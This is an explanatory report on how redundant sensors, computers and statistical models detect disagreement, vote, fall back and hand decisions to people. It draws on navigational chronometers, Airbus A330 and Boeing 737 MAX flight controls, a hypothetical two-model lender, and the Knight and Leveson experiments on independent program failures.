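# Fallback and human override when the components of an automated decision system disagree

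## What disagreement, fallback and override mean

Many automated systems use two or more sensors, computers or statistical models to answer the same question. An aircraft may carry several airspeed sensors, and a lender may score each applicant with more than one model. When the answers differ, the system can discard the odd one out, switch to a simpler mode, stop, or call a person.

Sailors faced this problem long before computers, and an old piece of advice was to go to sea with one chronometer or three, never two. A chronometer is a clock that keeps the time of a reference place, usually Greenwich, through a long voyage. The navigator works out local time from the sun and compares it with the chronometer to find the ship's longitude; each hour of difference equals fifteen degrees. If a ship's only two chronometers show different times, the navigator knows that at least one is wrong but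 not which.

*Wrinkles in Practical Navigation* (Lecky, 1918), a seamen's manual first published in 1881, describes a ship with two chronometers and a one-minute mistake in the correction supplied for one of them. Bad weather keeps the navigator from observing the sun for several days. When the chronometers are then compared, they differ by a quarter of a degree of longitude, about fifteen nautical miles at the equator. Dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, cannot show which chronometer is wrong, and Lecky warned that trusting it might double the error. He advised heading for a well-known point of land and taking careful sights there to find out.

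With three chronometers, Lecky thought it reasonable to suspect A if it differed from both B and C while B and C ran well together, especially if A was "an old offender". Carrying three was realistic by the middle of the nineteenth century. *Shadwell's Manual for the Accurate Determination of Meridian Distances by Chronometer* quotes the naval officer Charles Shadwell, whose handbook came out in 1855 and again in 1861, as saying that prices had fallen and that it was no longer unusual for a ship to carry three or more good chronometers, where it had formerly carried one.

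The old advice against carrying two chronometers undervalues the second one. A ship with a single chronometer has no spare and no way to notice a slow drift, whereas Lecky's navigator with two at least knows to look for land when they disagree. The advice is right that a known disagreement helps only if something else can settle it or there is a safe course to follow in the meantime. Lecky also wanted officers to compare their chronometers before sailing, when they could still easily settle a disagreement using time signals ashore.

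### The four steps

Every scheme for handling such a conflict has four steps in some form: detecting the disagreement, judging what it means, choosing a fallback, and letting a person take over or decide. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides fault tolerance in computer systems into two parts, error detection and system recovery. Four steps are more useful here because each can go wrong separately. For example, a system may notice a conflict at once and then discard the healthy component.

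In this report, a component is any sensor, computer, model, record or reviewer that answers the same question as another within one system. Components disagree when their answers differ by more than the tolerance the designers set, which is needed because even working components rarely give identical answers. In Lecky's specimen journal, one chronometer gained 1.6 seconds a day and another lost 3.1, so the gap between them should have widened by 4.7 seconds a day. Over one day it grew by 4.8 seconds, from 18 minutes 20.6 seconds to 18 minutes 25.4 seconds. The two clocks were therefore in good agreement even though they stood more than eighteen minutes apart, because the gap changed by within a tenth of a second of what the navigator expected.

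Engineers use two kinds of device or rule to detect disagreement. A comparator checks whether two components agree but does not identify which is right. A voter combines three or more answers into one, by majority or by taking the middle value. Either can mislead. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish a false alarm, which signals a loss of function when none has occurred, from an unsignalled failure, in which function is lost without warning. A narrow tolerance for differences between answers produces more false alarms, while a wide one lets more errors through.

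Judging what a disagreement means is harder than detecting it. Lecky once compared three newly arrived chronometers aboard a friend's ship and found that all three disagreed by minutes. He tried again with the same result, then checked the papers that listed each clock's error and rate, and found that someone had put them in the wrong boxes. With the papers in the right boxes, the chronometers agreed. The clocks had been working properly, and a vote among them could not have revealed the cause.

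Avizienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the event in which the service delivered departs from correct service. On the friend's ship, the fault was the mix-up of papers, the error was a set of wrong Greenwich times, and the failure, had the ship sailed, would have been a wrong position on the chart. The comparison exposed the error, but someone had to think of looking beyond the clocks to find the fault.

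Agreement can also mislead. Lecky passed on a warning that chronometers from a single maker may all run fastest at about the same temperature. Suppose that temperature is 80°F and the maker measured their rates at about 60°F. As the ship enters warmer weather, all the clocks gain on their stated rates together. They still indicate nearly the same longitude, but it is wrong. The navigator "would feel confidence in his position, and perhaps come to harm unexpectedly". This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components fail together, often with the same wrong answer. Avizienis and colleagues use the related term common-mode failures for failures caused by similar errors.

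A fallback is what the system does once it no longer relies on its normal output. The fallback for Lecky's navigator with two clocks was to steer for known land. Computer systems often have a degraded mode, which still offers some of the needed services. Avizienis and colleagues describe a range from minor reductions to emergency service and safe shutdown.

### A lender with two models

The chronometer example leaves out much that matters in office decisions, so we will also use a second example. A hypothetical lender uses two statistical models to estimate the probability that each loan applicant will repay. One model is built on credit-bureau records and the other on the applicant's bank transactions. If the two estimates differ by no more than a set amount, the lender's system approves or declines the loan automatically. Otherwise, it sends the application to an underwriter, an employee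 who decides whether to lend.

The designers of this scheme must first decide whether to compare the models' estimates or the decisions those estimates imply. Two nearly equal estimates can fall on opposite sides of the approval line, and two very different estimates can fall on the same side, so the two comparisons will send different applications to the underwriter.

Disagreement between the models also differs from low confidence in one of them. If both models place an applicant right at the approval line, they agree, but the decision is a close call for each. If one places the applicant far above the line and the other far below, each model alone would give a clear decision, and only comparing them reveals the doubt. Some systems act on low confidence through abstention, in which a model returns no answer on a case. Abstention needs only one model, but it depends on that model's own confidence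 figure, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. Disagreement with a second model can expose such a mistake, unless the second model makes it too.

Two models that give different probabilities can both be sound, whereas two chronometers that show different Greenwich times cannot both be right. For example, of the applicants to whom each model gives a 90% chance of repaying, about 90% may in fact repay. The models can still disagree about one person because they use different information, which can support different odds. The underwriter therefore has to work out whether a disagreement comes from a fault, such as a bank record attached to the wrong applicant, or only from this difference in information.

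### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and stay in without causing serious harm. A fail-safe system enters such a state when it detects a fault. For example, a train brakes to a standstill when it loses its signal. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, at least long enough to reach a safe state or hand over to a person. Fail-operational systems are more expensive, but designers need them where stopping is dangerous.

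An airliner in flight is the usual example of a system that cannot stop when its components disagree. Its airspeed sensors measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and ice can block them. If their readings diverge, the pilots or the automation must keep the aircraft flying fast enough to maintain lift, with less information than usual, while the crew finds out which reading is right.

Usage of "fail-safe" varies. Avizienis and colleagues define it by consequences. A system is fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and a failure is minor if the harm is about as great as the benefit that correct service would have brought. They call a system fail-halt if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all halts. A system can halt without failing safely. If a flight computer goes silent, whether the outcome is safe depends on what else can control the aircraft. Similarly,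 if the lender's scoring service stops for a day, the harm depends on how badly the applicants needed an answer that day.

In a fail-operational design, a voter that outvotes a faulty component hides the fault from anyone who looks only at the output. Avizienis and colleagues call this masking and warn that it can conceal a progressive and eventually fatal loss of redundancy, so practical designs generally add error detection. A ship that stops trusting one of its three chronometers has two left, which the old advice warned against because sailors can't tell which one is wrong if the two disagree.

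### Handover, referral and override

People enter these schemes through handovers, referrals and overrides, terms that are often confused. A handover transfers control of a running process from machine to person. For example, when an autopilot disconnects because the airspeed readings conflict, the crew takes control of an aircraft already in flight. A referral sends a single case to a person for decision, as the lender does with a disputed application, and the case can wait in a queue. In an override, a person replaces the system's output with another decision.

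An override can happen without a handover or a referral. For example, a manager at the lender may reverse an automatic approval on which both models agreed. A referral does not always lead to an override, since the underwriter may confirm what the system proposed. After a handover, there may be no machine output left to replace.

The distinction affects how many overrides a lender counts. If the models conflict and the system sends the application to an underwriter without a recommendation, the underwriter's decision is not an override, because there was no output to replace. If the system instead recommends one model's decision and the underwriter sides with the other model, that is an override, even though the applicant, the file and the result are the same. A low override rate may therefore mean that the models are good, that underwriters defer to them, or only that the system shows no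 recommendation when the models conflict.

Accountants and auditors use the word "exception" for something close to a referral. An exception is an item that fails an automated match or test and is set aside by the system for a person, such as an invoice that does not match its purchase order.

Whether the person is part of the system depends on where one draws its boundary. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish maintenance from fault tolerance because maintenance needs an outside agent, such as a repairer, but they add that repair can count as fault tolerance within a larger system that includes the people who do it. The underwriter can be treated the same way. A referral is a case the system could not answer if the system is only the two models, but it is part of the recovery if the system is the whole lender. In the larger system, the underwriter's mistakes are also the system's mistakes.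 The wider boundary fits the applicant's position better, since the applicant receives only the lender's decision.

### Where the lender and the aircraft differ

The aircraft and the lender follow the same four steps, but three differences decide how much one can learn from the other.

The time available to respond to a disagreement varies. An aircraft crew with conflicting airspeed readings has to act in flight, perhaps within seconds. An underwriter can usually take hours or days, and can ask for a payslip or telephone the applicant. A method that helps a pilot take over quickly may do little for an underwriter with a long queue of files.

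Another is whether a safe state exists. The aircraft is safe only on the ground, and someone has to fly it there. The lender can decline the application or leave it undecided, but neither option is necessarily safe for the applicant. Declining protects the lender's money but may do the applicant serious harm, and a delay can make a buyer lose the house. Ships could still wait safely off shore until the weather cleared, but their owners no longer wanted to pay for it. Lecky remarked in a later preface that those days were over, since fast steamers were too expensive to keep waiting.

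The last difference is whether anyone learns the right answer. Lecky's navigator reached land, took sights and found out which chronometer had failed, and could distrust it on the next voyage. After a flight, investigators can often reconstruct the true airspeed from other recorded data. The lender learns the answer only for the loans it makes, and only months or years later, when the borrower has repaid or defaulted. If the underwriter declines a disputed application, the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, and so can't tell which of its two models was closer to the truth.

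## How a system detects that its components disagree

Lecky's navigator compared his chronometers by hand and could judge whether a difference mattered. The flight control computers of an Airbus A330 compare three readings of the same angle 25 times a second, so their designers had to define in advance what counts as a disagreement. Designers usually start from one of three arrangements: two components with a comparator, three with a majority vote, or three with a rule that takes the middle reading.

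### Two components and a comparator

In the simplest arrangement, two identical modules do the same calculation in parallel and send their results to a comparator. According to *Redundancy in fault tolerant computing*, a set of lecture slides that draws on a textbook by Siewiorek and Swarz, this detects any single fault except one in the comparator. A faulty comparator may raise an alarm when the modules agree, or fail to raise one when they differ.

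Some designs check whether each component's output is plausible to find out which component is wrong. If one of a lender's models returns a repayment probability of 1.3, the system can discard that answer without comparing it to the other model's. The check can't identify the wrong answer when both are plausible.

Each of the A330's five flight control computers has two channels with separate processors, power supplies and memories, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. The command channel calculates how far to move a control surface, such as the elevators that pitch the nose up or down. The monitor channel repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the two differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, another computer takes over, so the system does not need to determine which channel is wrong.

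How much function the aircraft loses depends on which comparison fails. One of the three primary computers acts as master and calculates the orders for all the control surfaces. If its two channels disagree about those orders, the whole computer drops out. If they disagree only about the position of one surface, the computer stops controlling that surface and keeps its other functions. The position comparison also has a much shorter time limit.

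Designers must also decide where to compare data. Comparing it at many points inside a computer requires special circuitry. The Space Shuttle project was restricted to standard machines, and Sklaroff noted that comparing data at a computer's normal interface avoided the need for such circuitry. However, an error inside a computer then stays hidden until it affects the output.

Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, distinguish systems that require the outputs of healthy channels to match bit for bit from systems that accept any difference within a threshold. With exact matching, no one has to choose a threshold, but the channels must receive identical inputs and process them in the same way, so two credit models built on different records could not meet this standard.

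### Three components and a majority vote

With three modules and a yes-or-no question, the voter returns whichever answer at least two of them give. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, calculated how much this helps. Let R be the probability that one module works for as long as it is needed. Assume that the modules fail independently and that the voter never fails. The system then works in two situations:

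- all three modules work, with probability R³;
- exactly two work, with probability 3R²(1 − R), because any one of the three may be the one that fails.

Adding the two gives 3R² − 2R³. If R is 0.95, the result is 0.993, so voting cuts the probability of failure from 5% to about 0.7%. If R is 0.5, voting changes nothing. If R is 0.4, the result is 0.352, so the system is less reliable than a single module, because two failed modules outvote a good one more often than two good modules outvote a failed one.

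The formula slightly underestimates reliability for some faults, because two damaged modules do not always give the same wrong answer. In the lecture slides' example, one memory fails at location 127 and another at location 10. At each location two memories still hold the right value, so the vote is correct.

R can be as low as 0.4 for some cases even when its average is high. Suppose three credit models are each right about 95% of all applicants but only 40% of some unusual group, such as people who have recently moved from abroad. If the models' errors are independent within that group, taking a majority vote gives the group worse decisions than using a single model, even though it improves the lender's decisions overall.

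Reliability also falls with time. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered modules that fail at a constant rate, for which R = e^(−t/M), where t is the operating time and M is the mean time to failure. R drops to 0.5 when t reaches about 69% of M. After that, three complete computers and a voter are less likely to still be working than one computer alone.

One design divides the computer into smaller modules, triplicates each one and votes between stages. In one example, a computer had a 37% chance of lasting through its mission. Dividing it into 60 triplicated modules raised the chance to 95% if the voters were perfect. With voters that were each 99.9% reliable, reaching 95% took 67 modules. The chance peaked at 98.8% with about 1,000 modules, and dividing the computer further made it less reliable because the additional voters failed too often.

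A majority vote masks a faulty module. To find it, the system must also compare each module's answer with the result of the vote. Hitt and Mulcare describe a design with three active modules and a spare. When one module disagrees with the vote, the spare replaces it. When a second fails, the system disconnects it and continues with two. If one of those fails, the system can detect that the two disagree but not which one is wrong. In their example, the voter then takes the lower of the two signals, so that a faulty module cannot drive a control surface to its limit.

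### Taking the middle value

A majority vote needs answers that match, and measurements of a continuous quantity rarely do. According to the lecture slides, even one signal passed repeatedly through the same converter can produce numbers that differ in the last binary digit. A system with three readings can instead average all three, average the two closest, or take the median (the middle value).

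Suppose three airspeed sensors read 250, 252 and 400 knots. The average is about 301 knots, which is not close to any of them. The two closest readings average 251, and the median is 252. If only one sensor is wrong, the median lies within the range of the two healthy readings, however extreme the wrong one is. Using the median also requires no threshold, because the system does not have to decide whether any sensor has failed.

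For most flight data, the A330's computers calculate with the median and separately check each reading against it. If one reading differs from the median by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the computer ignores the relevant part of the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight. Rejecting the faulty source matters because a second failure could make the median wrong. The crew receives no warning of the rejection, so the pilots may not know that they have lost some redundancy.

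### How large a difference, and for how long

Every comparator needs one threshold for the size of a difference and another for how long it must last. The size threshold must exceed the differences that healthy components normally show. Sensors have manufacturing tolerances, and those on opposite sides of an aircraft meet slightly different airflow. Reading the sensors at different moments adds to the difference. If an angle is changing by 2 degrees a second and two computers read it 40 milliseconds apart, their readings differ by 0.08 degrees even when both sensors are perfect.

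The time setting, often called persistence, keeps the system from reacting to brief disturbances. Hitt and Mulcare cite studies in which permanent faults caused only a small fraction of detected errors and transient faults caused far more. A comparator that permanently disconnected a component at its first odd reading would soon shut out healthy equipment.

The system may act on wrong data while it waits. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS can move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.27 degrees a second, so each additional second of waiting could allow that much more unwanted movement. At that rate, a full MCAS command of 2.5 degrees takes a little over nine seconds.

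Designers also choose how to count the time that components disagree. One alert on the 737 MAX requires ten continuous seconds of disagreement, so a single second of agreement restarts the count. Another monitor on the same aircraft uses a counter that goes up during disagreement and down during agreement, and acts when the total reaches one second. The counter is better at catching an intermittent fault, although long enough gaps between episodes return it to zero.

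The lender can look for persistent disagreement across applications, but persistence has no obvious meaning within a single application, because each model usually scores it once. If the two models normally disagree on 4% of cases and suddenly disagree on 12% for a week, the lender should suspect a broken data feed before a change in the applicants.

### Missed faults and false stops

Combining several channels, like setting a tolerance, trades off missed faults against false alarms. Here, a channel is a sensor or model together with its test, which either signals a stop or gives no signal. Suppose each channel misses 1% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe situations, and the channels err independently.

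| Arrangement | The system stops when | Dangers missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | the channel calls for it | 1% | 2% |
| One-out-of-two | either channel calls for it | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Two-out-of-two | both channels call for it | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Two-out-of-three | at least two channels call for it | about 0.03% | about 0.12% |

A one-out-of-two system misses a danger only if both channels miss it, with probability 0.01 × 0.01. It stops falsely if either channel gives a false alarm, with probability 1 − 0.98². A two-out-of-two system stops only when both channels call for it, so it misses a danger if either channel does and stops falsely only if both give false alarms. A two-out-of-three system misses a danger if at least two channels miss it, with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³. The same calculation with 0.02 gives its rate of false stops.

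Two-out-of-three improves on the single channel in both respects, but it is not the best choice for every purpose. Take 100,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent:

- One-out-of-two would miss 0.1 frauds on average and stop about 3,920 honest transactions.
- Two-out-of-two would miss about 20 frauds and stop about 40 honest transactions.
- Two-out-of-three would miss 0.3 frauds and stop about 117 honest transactions.

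Leaving aside the cost of the third channel, one-out-of-two is better than two-out-of-three only if a missed fraud costs more than about 19,000 times as much as a false stop. Two-out-of-two is better than two-out-of-three only if a missed fraud costs less than about four times as much as a false stop. A designer with even a rough estimate of both costs can often choose from these ratios alone.

When the two channels disagree, a one-out-of-two system stops, while a two-out-of-two system carries on. A third option is to send the disputed cases to a person. In the example, the channels would disagree on about 3,900 transactions, of which only about 20 would be fraudulent. The reviewer would have to find one fraud among roughly 200 honest payments, and how many errors this prevents depends on how well a person can do that.

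Hitt and Mulcare define a voting system's reliability as the probability that it delivers a correct answer without signalling a problem, and its safety as that probability plus the probability that it signals a problem. A voter that refuses to answer whenever its modules differ is very safe by this definition but may not be very reliable. They warn that raising either can lower the other.

All these figures hold only if errors are independent. They understate the risk where common-cause failures are possible, meaning that one cause can make several components fail together. For example, ice probably blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 in 2009.

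### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. The first movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

Two of the aircraft's three flight data units worked normally throughout. The third began sending brief false values, or spikes, which it labelled as valid. Some spikes affected the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight control computers automatically push the nose down. The faulty unit at times reported 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2 degrees.

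A median of the three readings would have ignored these spikes, but the computers did not use the median for this angle. One sensor was on the left side of the fuselage and the other two were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too. The designers therefore used the average of the left-hand sensor and one right-hand sensor, limited how fast that average could change, and kept the median as a check.

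If either of the two sensors moved too far from the median, the computer stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted more than one second, the computer rejected the unit for the rest of the flight and used the third sensor in its place. After the 1.2 seconds, the computer accepted one new average without limiting its change or checking it against the median.

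These rules handled a single spike, because it would end before the computer checked again, and a lasting fault, because the unit would already have been rejected. They failed when one spike lasted less than a second and another was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. The computer then averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees to get about 26, and moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidestick inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

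Airbus reconstructed the spike timing by feeding different patterns of spikes into an engineering simulator. A false input of 26 degrees lasting about 0.4 seconds reproduced the recorded elevator movement. Reproducing the second pitch-down required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes.

The comparison between the command and monitor channels detected a disagreement too late to prevent the first pitch-down. The two channels read the sensors at slightly different moments and so calculated different elevator positions while the false value was fading. Two seconds after the pitch-down began, the system recorded a fault in the first computer and gave control of the elevators to the second. That computer used the same rules and received data from the same faulty unit. Less than three minutes later, it commanded the second pitch-down.

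The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this weakness in the filtering had caused a pitch-down. The designers had considered that two sensors might fail alike and outvote the correct one, but judged this extremely improbable. The ATSB found that they had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit, and their reviews, tests and simulations in 1991 and 1992 did not reveal the problem. According to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), a notice on the corrective action, Airbus redesigned the calculation so that incorrect data from any one unit can no longer affect it.

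### The 737 MAX before and after its redesign

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS originally acted on only one. When the angle was high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, which made the control column feel as heavy as regulations required. False high readings from one sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS shortly after take-off on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 189 people on the Lion Air flight and 157 on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The Lion Air sensor was a replacement that a repairer had calibrated wrongly.

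The aircraft was already designed to compare the two sensors and show the pilots an alert, AOA DISAGREE, when their readings differed. However, the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge, according to the US aviation regulator's review of the redesign (FAA, 2020). Even a working alert would only have informed the pilots, because MCAS did not use the comparison.

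In the redesigned system, the flight control computers compare the two sensors' readings once the flaps are up. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified duration, the computers disable MCAS for the rest of the flight, along with a related function that adjusts the stabiliser as speed changes. A warning light alerts the crew. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The FAA judged that this threshold would allow for normal variation while still preventing false data from activating MCAS.

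A fault can still produce a difference of less than 5.5 degrees, so the computers also use a form of middle-value selection. With only two sensors, they take the median of the two current readings and their own previous result. The result changes only when both readings are on the same side of it. For example, if the previous result is 5 degrees and one sensor stays at 5 while the other swings between 2 and 8, the result remains 5. However, the previous result is not independent evidence, and this method cannot correct a sensor that always reads 4 degrees too high.

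The redesign treats a known sensor failure differently from an unexplained disagreement. If a wire breaks, the unit that processes the sensor's signal detects the failure and stops marking the data as valid. MCAS then continues on the other sensor alone, although a further failure could produce at most one command of up to 2.5 degrees. A bent vane or wrong calibration leaves the signal looking valid, so the computers can detect only that the two readings conflict, and they shut MCAS down. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* lists greater integrity of angle-of-attack data as a later improvement, which one regulator had requested but regulators did not require for the return to service.

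The AOA DISAGREE alert, which shows pilots that the sensors are the problem, uses different settings from the monitor that disables MCAS. The alert now works on every 737 MAX, but it appears only when the sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than ten continuous seconds. A lasting difference of 7 degrees would therefore disable MCAS and turn on its warning light without triggering the alert.

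Boeing also added a monitor that compares the stabiliser commands of the two flight control computers, using the up-and-down counter described above. During test flights of the new software, a warning light came on falsely. Boeing traced this to differences in the data the computers were receiving and revised the software so that the standby computer uses the active computer's data when it checks the commands. The A330's designers had instead let its channels read the sensors at slightly different times, which the ATSB said made the monitoring more robust. Sharing data reduces false alarms, but the comparison then tests only the calculation, so if the shared data is wrong, both computers will produce the same wrong command.

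## Why components can agree and still be wrong

Comparing components reveals only the errors they do not share, as the shared data of the 737 MAX's computers illustrates. The failure rates in the previous section are based on the assumption that components err independently. When they do not, a system can miss many more errors while raising fewer alarms.

### How shared errors escape

Suppose two components answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong with probability p. There is only one wrong answer, so two wrong components always agree, and the comparator misses every case in which both are wrong. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how far their errors coincide. It is 0 if the components err independently and 1 if they always err together. Its definition is

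ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

where p² is the probability that both would be wrong under independence. Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The comparator raises an alarm when exactly one component is wrong. Either component may be the one at fault, so the probability of an alarm is 2 × (p − P(both wrong)), which equals 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). With p at 5%, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong, no alarm | One wrong, alarm |
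|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.75% |
| 1 | 5% | none |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 halves the number of alarms but makes undetected errors more than ten times as common. Someone who watched only the alarms would conclude that the system had improved.

Fewer alarms can also mean better components. Two independent components that are each wrong 2.4% of the time disagree on 4.75% of cases too, but they are both wrong on only 0.06%. An accurate, independent pair can therefore have the same alarm rate as a less accurate pair with shared errors. To tell them apart, someone has to find the right answers for a sample of cases, including cases where the components agree.

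When more than two answers are possible, two wrong components may give different answers, and the comparator then detects the disagreement. So in this case the formula gives an upper limit on undetected errors.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One way to keep the correlation between components' errors low is to have different people build each component. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

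Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from one specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students each wrote a program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work among themselves. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

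The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and checked the results against a twenty-eighth program that had already gone through several million test cases. Six of the students' programs never failed, the average one failed on 0.07% of cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%.

More than one program failed on 1,255 of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, this would have happened on about 127 cases. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one California program failed on all of them. By chance, the two would probably not have shared a single failure.

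Many of the common faults were subtle mistakes in mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results at a computer's limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. In a questionnaire, the student programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

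Voting still helped, with a majority in a group of three programs failing on about 0.004% of cases when averaged across the possible groups, roughly 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. Reliability also varied widely between groups, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

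### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy of dependable computing, and three of his former students rejected the experiment as a test of N-version programming. They argued that a class assignment with no prescribed development method measured only a casual way of working. They said a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where teams wrote the same program in six languages. The 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

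In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many faults in their own programs did this, sometimes from unrelated parts of the code. They could find no test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification fixed so much of the design, including algorithms, that the teams had little room to differ.

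The reply is combative and gives only one side, but it also reports a result that is hard for the critics to dismiss. A team led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, analysed 20 programs written at four universities with a method close to UCLA's. The team also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

Neither experiment shows how professional teams would do on large systems. Students wrote the programs, and the Virginia and Irvine programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used and did not claim that N-version programming never works. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the low failure rates required for the most demanding uses, such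 as flight controls that may fail at most once in a billion hours.

### Why hard cases defeat several versions at once

Programmers who never meet can still produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*, turned this idea into a model. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program picked at random, from all those that teams might write, fails on input x. The teams work separately, so two programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the system will meet gives

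P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ and Var(θ) is its variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In terms of the earlier formula, ρ equals Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)).

The hypothetical lender shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10% of its applicants have short or unusual records, and each of its two models misjudges 41% of these applicants but only 1% of the rest. Each model is then wrong 5% of the time. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both models are wrong on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.69%, of applicants. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent across all applicants. If one model is wrong, the applicant probably has a short or unusual record, so the chance that the other model is also wrong rises from 5% to 34%.

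Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that different inputs may be hard for each. If θA and θB are the two difficulty functions, then

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, two versions, one from each method, fail together less often than independent versions would. Suppose the lender's credit-bureau model is less accurate for people who have just arrived from abroad, while its bank-transaction model is less accurate for people who keep most of their money at another bank. If each group is a tenth of applicants, the groups don't overlap, and the error rates are the same as before, both models are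 wrong on only 0.09% of applicants.

| Where the two models struggle | Both wrong | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| With the same tenth of applicants | 1.69% | 6.6% |
| Equally with everyone | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| With two different tenths | 0.09% | 9.8% |

There is little evidence that real systems reach the bottom row. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. The survey found no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

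Deliberate diversity still helps on average when two versions are equally reliable and the system is safe as long as either works. Littlewood and colleagues note that in a majority vote among three versions, mixing methods can give a worse result than using one method throughout. Mixing can also do harm if the second method is much weaker, because a program built with it may fail on inputs that are hard for the first program more often than another program from the better method would.

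Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Every version follows the same requirements, so a mistake there affects all of them. Identical copies of a program also offer no protection against a design fault. In 2023, a single flight plan stopped both the main and the backup computer that processed flight plans for UK air traffic control because both ran the same program.

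### Two frozen sensors

The same reasoning applies to hardware, with harsh conditions in place of hard inputs. Littlewood showed in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that whenever redundant components' chance of failing varies with the environment, they are less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently. Water and cold had this effect on the angle-of-attack sensors of an Airbus A320 in 2008.

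On 27 November that year, XL Airways Germany flight 888T left Perpignan, France, so its crew could check the aircraft's systems before returning it to its owner, Air New Zealand. The crew lost control during a low-speed check and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board, according to the *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau.

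James Albright, a pilot, quotes the BEA's findings in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (2016). Three days before the flight, someone had rinsed the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors, and water had entered two of the three. The water froze at cruising height, and within about two minutes both sensors had stuck, one at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.8. Both values were normal for cruise and they nearly matched, so the monitoring system gave no warning.

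About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed the aircraft to test the automatic protection that should prevent a stall. Because two sensors were stuck at a cruising angle, the protection did not act, and the speed display showed limits that were too low. The pilots kept waiting for the protection to act until the stall warning sounded at 99 knots.

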